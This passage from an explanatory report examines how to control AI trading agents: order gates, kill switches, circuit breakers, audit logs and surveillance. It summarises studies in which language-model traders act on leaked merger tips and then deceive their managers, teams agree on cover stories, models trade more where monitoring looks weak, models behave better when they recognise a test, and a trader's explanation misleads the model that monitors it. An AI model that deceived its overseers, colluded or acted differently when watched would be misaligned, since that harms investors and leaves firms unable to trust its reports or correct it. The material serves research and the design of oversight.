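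In each 12-minute session, one of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, had one of two trading tasks. In the first, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply (a lot is a standard quantity). In the second, it acted as a market maker and could hold a position of no more than 30 lots, long or short. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own waiting orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. In half the sessions, the prompt also contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

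One of the two gates, the per-order gate, rejected an order if it was more than twice the amount other traders usually had waiting at the best price, if it would give the account orders at a third price level on the same side, or if it would trade against the account's own orders. The other, the aggregate gate, added the same size limit on the total of the new order and all the account's waiting orders on that side. In some tests the gates also blocked an account that had cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders.

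The researchers ran 1,440 sessions with Haiku and 240 with Sonnet, on simulated markets in which other traders withdrew their orders, a trend reversed or the price jumped. They used fixed rules to check the models' orders for signs of spoofing and self-matching. Neither model triggered any rule while buying. As market makers, both sometimes matched their own orders, which was the only type of violation found.

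| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
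| Haiku 5.5 | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder is the closest thing in this experiment to a promise, because it relies on the model to restrain itself. It reduced the share of Sonnet's sessions with self-matches from a third to one in 15, with no clear effect on how much Sonnet traded. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, which made it trade less without any measurable benefit. A firm would therefore have to test such an instruction again with every model it uses.

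The gate reduced self-matches to zero because it rejects every order that would cause one. It rejected 16 of Sonnet's orders for this reason, so the model's own conduct had not become reliable, and self-matches would probably return if the broker switched the gate off. A broker's report of "no self-matches this month" would therefore show only that the gate worked. To learn how the agent behaves, the broker has to record the orders the gate rejects.

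Suppose a surveillance rule raises an alert when an account's waiting orders reach three times the usual amount, but the gate caps them at twice the usual amount. The rule can then never raise an alert, so the absence of alerts is not evidence that it works. Nandi and colleagues prove a more general version of this point.

The gate also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%, across both prompts. Of 89 rejected orders, the cap on the total stopped nine, the self-match check stopped 16, and the rule against a third price level stopped 63. A firm could probably recover much of the lost trading by relaxing that last rule, at the risk of allowing some spoofing that uses several price levels.

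The experiment is small. Sonnet's 30 sessions in each row used only 15 different simulated price paths. Even if all 30 were independent, two self-matches in 30 sessions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The study covers two models from one developer and one wording of the reminder, and it has not been peer reviewed. It also excludes 7 to 8% of sessions because the simulator could not read a reply from the model. Self-matches often happen by accident, when a market maker posts a new price before cancelling the old one, so the results are better evidence about carelessness than about deliberate abuse. They do not show how well a promise would hold if an agent could profit by breaking it.

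### Why the limit must apply to the total

The same study's tests of scripted traders show more directly why a limit on single orders is inadequate. The usual amount at the best price in the simulated market was ten lots, so the per-order gate rejected any order above 20 lots. One script placed six orders of ten lots at the same price, traded two lots on the other side and cancelled what remained of the six orders. Each order was within the limit, but together they totalled 60 lots.

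Over 40 runs, this script made exactly the same average profit with the per-order gate as without it, about 22 of the simulator's units. With the cap on the total, it lost about 26. These figures depend on a price response that the researchers chose, in which prices jump once the waiting orders are one-sided enough, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

A cap on the total does not stop all manipulation. Nandi and colleagues also had a program search for patterns of orders that would benefit from misleading other traders without setting off the fixed rules, and it found some. The patterns raised no alerts in 2,400 test sessions, and in many of the simulated markets they gained from the price moves they caused, even with the gates in place. They still lost money overall, but the gains made the losses smaller.

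In a rough comparison of the best patterns the researchers found, the cap cut this gain by around 40%. A cap half as high cut it by around 60 to 67%, but also shut out the simulation's larger honest market makers almost completely. The researchers warn that these figures compare results from different sets of tests. They also checked their assumptions in a second simulator, where large displays of orders moved the price no more than small ones did. If real markets work like that, both the gains from such patterns and the benefit of the cap are smaller than the main results suggest.

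When the researchers asked Sonnet to design such patterns, it refused in all 240 attempts. This gives some support to training rules into models. But the researchers tested only one model with one prompt, and the simple search program that found the patterns had no such rules. Fixed limits therefore need surveillance after the event to back them up.

### The kill switch

If an agent gets past the earlier checks or begins to malfunction, the firm can cancel its orders and cut it off. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. To do this, the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. If a firm runs five agents through one account without labelling their orders, it would have to stop all five in order to stop any one of them.

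According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a single decision should be enough for a firm to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once, though the firm does not need a single button for everything. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures, because a large firm that suddenly withdraws all its orders may disrupt the market.

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that does not answer to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, because someone who shares in a strategy's profits may wait too long to stop it. Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute it delayed.

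A kill switch cancels waiting orders but does not reverse trades. If Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Stopping an agent partway through a set of trades can also add risk. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone stops it between the two trades and the market falls 3%, the firm loses about $30,000 that the second trade would largely have covered. The firm therefore needs a plan for handling any positions the agent leaves open, and a person to carry it out.

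The switch should also work without the agent's cooperation. A language model told to "stop trading" might misunderstand the instruction or not read it until its next step. Revoking its permission at the broker works whatever the model does. A customer who disconnects an agent should also check that its waiting orders have been cancelled, because removing its access may not cancel them.

### The circuit breaker

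Exchanges can halt trading for everyone. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each share also has a price band, and trading in that share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds.

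*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires each trading venue to set out how it manages volatility and which checks it makes before and after trades. The thresholds vary by venue.

A circuit breaker uses no information about who is trading or why, so it works equally well against a faulty agent, a false rumour and a human panic, but it cannot single out the agent at fault. It also misses most market abuse, which moves prices far less than the 7% needed to trigger a market-wide halt. Even the false tariff rumour of April 2025 did not trigger one, because the index was down at most 4.7% and the breaker does not respond to rises.

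### Stopping AI agents across the whole market

A firm's controls and kill switch cover only that firm. The 10,000 agents that each bought 500 shares would all have been within their limits, and no firm would have had a reason to stop its own. Sarah Breeden based her case for wider controls on this problem. In her June speech, she said the question had broadened from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the models do together. She suggested studying guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Another idea was to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

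Breeden raised these as subjects for research and did not propose a design. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers still saw a potential change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

Human approval of each action, which Breeden thinks unrealistic, would not fill the gap. An agent that makes one decision a second makes 23,400 in an American trading day. Human attention is better used for choosing the limits, approving unusually large orders and operating the kill switch.

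The main objection to market-wide halts is that they stop people from selling when they need to. Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares that she bought partly with borrowed money. The price falls from $100 to $93, trading halts, and when trading reopens the price is $85. She has lost another $8,000 because she couldn't sell at $93, and her lender may now sell the shares. Investors who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it starts, which can trigger it sooner.

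In January 2016, China tried a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days of use. Prices had already been falling, so the breaker may not have caused the crash, but the two thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to rush to sell when trading resumed.

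Defenders of halts reply that the investor might have done worse without one. If the other buyers had withdrawn, she might have sold at $80 to whoever was left. A pause gives people time to check whether a story is true and to place new buy orders. This argument is strongest when prices fall because of a mistake, such as a false report that thousands of agents have acted on, and weakest when the bad news is real.

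A halt that applied only to AI agents would leave human sellers free to trade, but the exchange would need reliable labels to identify the agents' orders. If agents supplied many of the waiting buy orders, removing those orders would lower the price other sellers could get. A partial halt that let agents close positions but not open new ones would still allow selling, which is usually how positions are closed in a crash. Limiting how fast agents can trade might do less harm than stopping them completely, and simulations such as Project Logos could compare the two before anyone tries either in a real market.

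Whoever operates such a switch would also need information from many firms. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a system with four layers. A small module beside each model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and the firm would run a second set of checks on all its models. Regulators would run software agents to search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors would provide the fourth layer. Kurshan and colleagues want the layers to be separate and varied, so that an attacker who takes over one does not control the rest. Firms cannot build the regulators' layer themselves, and it would require them to share data that many would prefer to keep private.

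### Proving that the checks ran

An outsider who relies on these controls has to trust that the firm used them. Christiana Aristidou, the technology lawyer, told Adoni that she expects future laws to require cryptographic attestations, agent credentials that others can verify, and logs that reveal tampering.

The simplest version uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Altering the file changes the code. A firm could give a regulator the hash of its limits each morning. In a later dispute, the firm would hand over the limits themselves, and the regulator could check whether they produced the same code.

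A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would go further. A fund could prove that none of its purchases exceeded 1% of a share's daily volume while keeping its orders secret from competitors. Nandi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Ailiya Borjigin and Cong He to combine zero-knowledge audits with a shield that blocks forbidden orders as the agent trades.

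Such a proof covers only the rule and the data that the firm puts into it. If the fund left out a second account at another broker, the proof could be valid even though the fund had broken its limit. The broker or the exchange would therefore have to confirm that the list of orders was complete. A proof is also easiest to write for a numerical limit. A rule against misleading other traders would first need a definition that a program could check.

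## Telling kept restraint from hidden manipulation

Because controls can keep an agent within its limits, a year without a breach does not show whether the agent would have stayed within them on its own. Suppose three agents each buy 5,000 shares of the same company at $20 on Monday. On Thursday a rival offers to buy the company for $26 a share, and each agent's customer has gained $30,000.

The restrained agent bought because the company's published accounts looked strong, and it would not have traded on a leaked takeover plan even if nobody could ever find out. The opportunistic agent bought for the same reason, but it would have used a leak if its firm had not been reviewing its sessions that week. The deceptive agent bought because it had read a leaked plan, and it told its manager that the accounts looked strong. The exchange has the same record for all three, a purchase of 5,000 shares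 at $20.

A firm can reasonably give the restrained agent more freedom. The opportunistic agent is safe only while the monitoring lasts, and the deceptive agent is already doing harm. These labels describe conduct rather than fixed character, because the same model may behave in all three ways under different conditions.

### Evidence beyond the order record

| Evidence | Restrained agent | Opportunistic agent | Deceptive agent |
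|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct with no sign of monitoring | Stays the same | Abuse begins | Abuse continues |
| Conduct as the gain from cheating rises | Stays the same | Abuse begins once the gain exceeds the expected penalty | Abuse continues and may grow |
| Match between stated reasons and trades | Good | Good while someone is watching | Poor, unless the agent invents reasons that fit |

To test how a model behaves without signs of monitoring, a firm can run the same scenario twice, once with a notice that compliance staff read every session and once without it, and record both runs. The firm still can't be sure that the model treats the session without the notice as private.

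To test the effect of temptation, the firm can offer the same leaked tip with a possible gain of $100, then $10,000, then $1 million. An agent that weighs gains against penalties will start to cheat somewhere on that scale, which a test that stops at $100 would miss. In the same way, the trading firm whose temptation kept doubling broke its promise in the seventh year.

In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment outside trading, in which language models played the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' assets to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how readily they did so, and expected profit, attitude to risk and regulation generally shifted their choices as economic theory predicts. Conduct that responds to incentives this way is closer to opportunism than to restraint.

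### The insider-trading experiment of 2023

The best-known test of whether a trading agent hides its reasons used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described it in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023).

GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. It could look up market information, place trades, reason in a private space and write to its manager, Amy. The scenario pressured it to produce better results. A colleague, Sally, then told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody instructed it to use the tip or to lie.

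GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about 90% of those runs, its report to Amy concealed the tip and gave another reason, such as market trends. It usually kept to that story when she asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

The researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the tip and the pressure the same. GPT-4 traded on the tip much less often when the instructions strongly discouraged it. A firm can therefore reduce the risk with little effort by adding such an instruction to the prompt, but the resulting restraint disappears if a user deletes the instruction.

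Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the experiment's prompt supplied both Alpha's role and its objective, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader rather than pursuing a dishonest aim of its own. The investors who sold to Alpha would lose the same amount either way. The remedy would differ, though, because a firm can correct bad instructions itself but needs the developer to correct a tendency in the model.

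### What newer models did with the tip

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a rerun of this scenario on seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The researchers used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination of model, instructions and pressure 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a trade, and one traded and reported to the manager. This made 14,000 single-agent runs and as many team runs.

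| Condition | Single agents that traded on the tip | Teams that traded on the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance of getting caught | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| High chance of getting caught | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Existential threat | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| All five conditions | 35.4% | 68.2% |

When warned of a higher chance of getting caught, single agents cut their insider trading from 45% of runs to 22%, so they were behaving opportunistically. A firm that tested a single agent only under strict monitoring would measure the lower rate and could face the higher one where monitoring looked weak. Teams responded much less to the same warning, and 61.5% of their runs still ended in an insider trade, so fear of detection was not enough to make these models comply.

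Single agents and teams that traded on the tip both concealed or misrepresented it in about 91% of the reports that followed. When the manager asked directly, 96.5% of the single agents that had hidden the tip kept up the deception, as did 99.8% of the teams. Teams deceived the manager more often overall mainly because they made more insider trades. Onyame and colleagues also found teams whose members agreed on cover stories.

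Instructions still had a large effect. Single agents traded on the tip, hid it and kept denying it in 7% of runs with ethical instructions and 60% with ruthless ones. For teams, the figures were 37% and 83%. Even with ethical instructions, a team under existential threat deceived its manager to the end in 80% of runs.

Training for honesty worked better. The researchers trained the models on general examples of admitting dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions, none of them about insider trading. Sustained deception fell from 31% to 16% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. In a further stage, a small model already trained for honesty corrected each model's own answers word by word, which reduced the rates to 6% and 15%. Honesty learned in one setting can therefore carry over to another, which supports asking developers to train restraint into a model. But even 6%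 would be far too high for a product that thousands of people use.

These rates are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would behave, because those models are much more capable than the seven tested. An automated judge classified the runs, but a person who checked 700 of them agreed with it every time. The scenario has been public since 2023, so it may be in newer models' training data.

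In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a different question with more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi K3. Each model traded in a simulated market with rules such as a daily price limit or a ban on reselling shares bought the same day. The simulator rejected orders that broke the rules or failed for practical reasons, such as a lack of cash. On average, it rejected 8.9% of Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi's. All three models had higher rejection rates when told to maximise profit than when given neutral instructions, while instructions to avoid detection made no consistent difference.

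Astra's low figure is partly due to inactivity. It placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Fable, and a session without orders counted as zero rejections. Without those sessions, the averages are roughly 15% for Astra and 13% for Claude Fable, which reverses their order. An agent that hardly trades will have a clean record whether or not it shows restraint, so a test should report how much honest trading took place.

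Nandi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Avinash Kumar Pandey and Swati Rajwal, presented at the International Conference on AI in Finance (ICAIF), that evaluated language models' ethical judgment of market-abuse cases. A model must be able to recognise abuse to follow a conduct restraint, but judging someone else's case well does not guarantee that it will behave well itself. GPT-4 usually went ahead with insider trading even though it had information that management disapproved.

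### Checking reasons against trades

An agent's stated reasons can contradict its orders even when it isn't trying to hide anything. In one session that Luo and colleagues recorded, a DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the market's 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. The contradiction was plain in its own explanation, so this looks like a mistake, not a cover-up.

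An agent's reasons can also match its orders and still mislead, because the agent can invent a plausible reason afterwards. Shkolnikov showed this with a guessing game in which two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, received ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain its own secret choice. Yet when asked later which option they had chosen, the models named one, and their answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt fixed the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability.

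The models' explanations likewise fitted whatever answer the models had just given. An investigator who asks an agent in March why it bought shares in January will therefore get an explanation written in March, which may have nothing to do with why it bought them. Reasons recorded before the order are better evidence, though they too may leave out the real cause.

A single false report is also weak evidence of deception. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, and Shkolnikov found that this could produce a false answer even when the model assigned a higher probability to the true one. An investigator should therefore repeat the session many times and count how often the false answer appears.

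If an agent gives false answers because they mislead, it should give fewer of them to someone who already knows the truth. Shkolnikov tested this using Alpha and Amy again. The models leaned more towards concealing the tip when Amy did not know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative wording.

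In the same study, an instruction to maximise returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would have lost them the profit. The researcher's checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered what they would gain or lose by concealing it. A tester who raises the gain from cheating and sees no change in behaviour should therefore check that the model registered the amount before concluding that it is restrained.

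Instead of relying on an agent's explanation, an investigator can change one input and rerun the decision. Suppose an agent bought shares after opening a leaked merger plan and said it did so because the company's accounts looked strong. The investigator reruns the session 100 times with the leaked plan and 100 times without it. If the agent buys in 90 runs with the plan and only 10 without it, the plan explains most of the purchases. If it buys in about 90 runs both times, the accounts were probably reason enough, although the agent should still not have traded while it held the plan.

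### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent goes through 300 test sessions, each with a chance to cheat, and never does. Its true rate of cheating could still be above zero. If it cheats in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing no breach in 300 independent sessions is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

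(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

An agent that cheated in 1% of sessions would pass the whole test about once in 20 attempts, so a pass rules out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Over a million similar sessions, that still allows up to about 10,000 breaches. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot establish that.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean sessions approximates the upper limit on the breach rate. After 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is about 0.1%, or 1,000 breaches per million sessions. To lower it to one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean sessions.

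Real agents can reach such numbers quickly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, each trading real cryptocurrency from its own account. The agents called their model 7.5 million times in 21 days. If the model had a chance to cheat on every call and took it 1% of the time, there would have been 75,000 breaches.

A limit of 1% is less alarming if agents rarely see information they could misuse. Suppose each of the 300 test sessions contained a leaked merger plan, but only one real session in 1,000 does. In a million real sessions, the agent would have about 1,000 chances to misuse a leak, so the 1% limit would mean at most about ten breaches. To make this calculation, the firm has to find out how often its agents encounter such information.

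The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent. If a tester ran the same 15 scenarios 20 times each, and the agent always did the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 sessions would provide only as much evidence as 15. The limit would then be about 18%. A tester therefore learns more from varied scenarios than from repeating a few. The tester also needs to run a new test whenever the developer changes the model.

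### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in a real market. A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested, and an opportunistic agent would then look restrained.

Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this problem together in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after this training, across a wide range of test scenarios.

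Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may be due to the models getting better at recognizing tests, so the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers also found evidence that models became less likely to act covertly when they reasoned that they were in a test, and more likely when they reasoned that they were not.

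Even a moderate ability to recognise tests can make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose an agent trades on leaked plans in 5% of the sessions it treats as real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, only about 30 of 300 test sessions provide evidence about its real conduct. Its chance of passing all 30 is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A tester who assumed that all 300 counted would put the upper limit on the rate of such trading at 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

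Testers can make a test harder to recognize by building scenarios from real sessions, with the same data, tools and routine work, and adding a temptation to only a few of them. They can also use paper accounts, which follow live prices without sending orders to an exchange. The team behind the cryptocurrency fleet gave most of the agents on its next platform paper accounts, each with $10,000 of pretend money. If an agent behaves better in a paper account than in a similar real one, it may be telling them apart.

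Checking the model's reasoning for mentions of a test helps too, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. If a firm penalised an agent for incriminating reasoning, the agent could also learn to leave that reasoning out of the text, and the firm would lose its best warning.

### How surveillance works

Once an agent is trading in a real market, outsiders depend on surveillance. A program searches a list of order events for suspicious sequences. Each entry gives the order's time, account, share, side, price and size, and whether it was placed, changed, cancelled or filled. For spoofing, the program might flag any account that displays a large buy order, sells a few seconds later and then cancels the buy order. Staff review the flagged cases and pass the serious ones to a regulator.

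EU rules also require a firm reporting a trade to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. If an AI agent picks a share and a fixed-rule program splits up the order, the report contains a code for each. Exchanges keep similar information for orders that never traded, including cancelled spoofing orders.

These codes let an investigator gather everything one algorithm did at a firm, even if its orders were mixed with those of human traders. But each firm assigns its own codes, so the codes don't show whether two firms' agents run on the same language model. An investigator who suspects a fault in the model has to ask each firm which model it uses.

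The United States has a more centralised system, the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create it, after regulators had taken months to reconstruct the "flash crash" of May 2010 from separate records. It tracks orders in American-listed shares and options from broker to exchange, including every change and cancellation. A customer has the same code at every broker, so an investigator can find a trader who buys through one broker and spoofs through another. Brokers generally report each day's events by the next morning, so regulators can use the data to investigate an abuse but not to stop it.

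The trail has been controversial because of privacy and cost. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to supply individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth, so investigators now have to get a person's identity from the broker. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the system, and the argument over who should pay for it continued. Both decisions left the order records in place.

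Neither system records what an agent read or what its user told it to do, so the three agents that each bought 5,000 shares would still look the same in both.

### Why most alarms are false

Like an automatic block on orders, surveillance catches mostly honest activity when abuse is rare. Suppose 1% of sessions are abusive and a detector flags all of them, but also flags 15% of honest sessions. Of 10,000 sessions, 100 are abusive and 9,900 are honest. The detector flags all 100 abusive sessions and 1,485 honest ones, so only about 6% of its 1,585 alarms are correct.

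In general, if a fraction r of sessions is abusive, and the detector catches a fraction s of those and flags a fraction f of honest ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

With r at 1% and s at 100%, f has to fall to about 1% before half the detector's alarms are right. If only one session in 1,000 is abusive and f is still 15%, fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. The share of alarms that are right therefore falls as abuse becomes rarer, even if s and f stay the same.

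The 15% comes from the TradeGauntlet simulations by Nandi and colleagues, in which a detector flagged 15 of 100 sessions of one large, honest market maker and none of 400 sessions of other honest traders. Repeated false alarms about the same trader also create a risk that staff will ignore a real one, since people who have dismissed a market maker's last 14 alarms may dismiss the 15th.

Language models can help review the records, but they also produce many false alarms. Luo and colleagues gave several models 900 marked trades, half of which were part of a simulated abuse. They also tested logistic regression, a simple statistical method, trained on 900 labelled examples. The table uses their averages to estimate how each would do if only 1% of trades were abusive.

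| Detector | Abusive trades caught | Honest trades flagged (estimate) | Alarms that are right if half of trades are abusive | Alarms that are right if 1% are abusive (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 75% | 25% | 75% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 62% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The simple method did best, though it had the advantage of labelled examples from the same simulator. The language models had also relied on clues a real market would not provide. Account names had hinted at a trader's role, and every model's score fell when the researchers replaced those names with neutral ones.

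A trader can also mislead the monitor that checks it. In another test, the models had to decide whether orders broke the simulator's rules. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 6% of the forbidden orders when it saw only the facts, and 15% when it also saw the trader's explanation. Explicitly telling it to check the order against the rules reduced the share to under 2%. The other models showed no clear effect, but as a precaution a firm can easily have the monitor judge an order before it reads the trader's explanation.

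A second check can make the workload manageable. Suppose staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,585 alarms, or about 530 hours in all. If a second program keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 95% of the false ones, staff review only 90 true alarms and about 74 false ones, which takes about 55 hours, but they miss ten abusive sessions. For this to work, the second program must use different evidence, such as the agent's instructions or the files it opened, because two programs that both check cancelled orders will flag the same honest market maker.

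### What an investigator needs to rebuild a decision

Suppose one of the three agents from Monday raises an alarm after the takeover offer. A full log of the decision might look like this:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 9:30:00 | The customer's instruction: buy undervalued industrial shares for up to $100,000 |
| 9:30:41 | The agent opens an email attachment with the draft terms of a takeover |
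| 9:30:58 | The agent's reasoning mentions the offer price of $26 |
| 9:31:04 | The broker's automatic checks approve the order |
| 9:31:05 | The agent buys 5,000 shares at $20, under a numbered order |
| 16:05:00 | The agent's report to its manager cites strong accounts |

The exchange's record contains only the purchase at 9:31:05. The customer's instruction could also show an investigator that the customer had not asked for an insider trade. The attachment shows that the agent had the information before it bought, and the report shows that the agent left this out. Together these entries identify the deceptive agent, whether or not a court would accept them as proof of intent.

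The log must therefore record everything the agent received and when, including web pages, files, stored memories and messages from other agents. Messages are especially important for teams like those that Onyame and colleagues tested. The agent that gathers information may receive a tip, while the agent that trades sees only a "buy" recommendation that doesn't mention the tip. If the firm kept only the trading agent's log, the trade would look honest.

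The log should also record each order that the broker's checks rejected, with the reason, because the exchange has no record of it. For each accepted order, the log should include the order number so that an investigator can match the order to the exchange's records.

To rerun a decision with one input removed, an investigator also needs the exact model version, its settings and the tools it could use. Developers regularly withdraw old models, which makes the test impossible. A firm that must keep its logs for five years should ask the model's developer to keep that version available for the same period. Some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the firm may also need an agreement that lets an investigator see the full reasoning.

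Storing the logs is a minor obstacle. At 20 kilobytes a call, the cryptocurrency fleet's 7.5 million calls would take up about 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a harder problem, because the logs would contain customers' emails, holdings and plans. A firm can limit who may read the logs and require a reason for each search.

The restrained agent and the opportunistic one both bought the shares honestly on Monday, so even a perfect log of that trade would not distinguish them. The firm would have to compare sessions under different levels of monitoring. For example, it could tell its agents that staff now review only one session in 20, while still recording them all. If the agents then trade more often after opening confidential files, their earlier restraint probably depended on the reviews.

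## What the law can do after a breach

Even when the logs show that an agent manipulated a market, an authority has to find a person or firm to hold responsible. Suppose a small fund connects an agent to its account and tells it only to earn the highest return it can. Over three months, the agent places 2,000 large buy orders, sells shares or stock-index futures while each one is waiting, and cancels each one seconds later. It makes $1 million this way. Nobody at the fund asked for this or noticed it.

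A human trader who did the same on purpose would break the law in the United States, the EU and the UK. Whether the fund has broken the law depends largely on which rule applies, because some rules require an authority to prove more about anyone's state of mind than others do.

| Rule | Operative words | State of mind the authority must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) (US shares) | "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" | Intent to deceive or manipulate, or recklessness |
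| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) (US shares) | "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others" | That purpose |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban (US futures) | "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent to cancel, at the time of the order |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 (US futures) | "intentionally or recklessly" | Intent or recklessness |
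| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 (EU and UK) | "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" | None in the text, for an administrative breach |
| Financial Services Act 2012, section 90 (UK crime) | "creates a false or misleading impression" | Intent to create that impression |

### The American tests

American authorities often use section 10(b) against share manipulation. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the section requires scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept recklessness, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care when the danger was known or obvious. Proving intent or recklessness is a central difficulty when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself, according to Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026).

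The fund's staff did not intend to mislead anyone, so the SEC would have to argue that they were reckless. It could point to published experiments in which trading agents broke rules under pressure to perform, and to an instruction that asked for returns and set no limits. The fund could answer with the TradeGauntlet experiment, in which two current models set off no spoofing alarms, as evidence that the danger was not obvious. But if the exchange asked in week five about the cancelled orders and the fund left the agent running, the SEC could much more easily argue that the staff were reckless about the later orders.

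The SEC can also sue under section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which bans conduct in the sale of securities that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser". The Supreme Court held in 1980 that negligence is enough under this provision. The people who bought from the agent at inflated prices are purchasers, so the fund might be liable merely for failing to test or watch the agent. The gap in American civil law is therefore narrower than it would be under section 10(b) alone. A criminal charge would still require wilful conduct.

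Congress banned spoofing in futures markets by name in 2010. Law Journal Newsletters' *"Spoofing" as Fraud* (2019) quotes the definition, which depends on the "intent to cancel". According to The National Law Review, the authorities must show that the trader had this intent when submitting the order, and the CFTC has said since 2013 that recklessness is not enough. For the fund's futures trades, the CFTC would do better to rely on Rule 180.1, its general ban on manipulative devices, which covers reckless conduct.

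Investigators would have less evidence of intent than prosecutors had in the first criminal trial under the spoofing ban. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader who had commissioned two programs to place and cancel large orders. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer also testified that Coscia wanted the software to "pump the market". An investigator could calculate similar percentages for the fund's agent, but no programmer could give such testimony, because the fund had asked only for a return.

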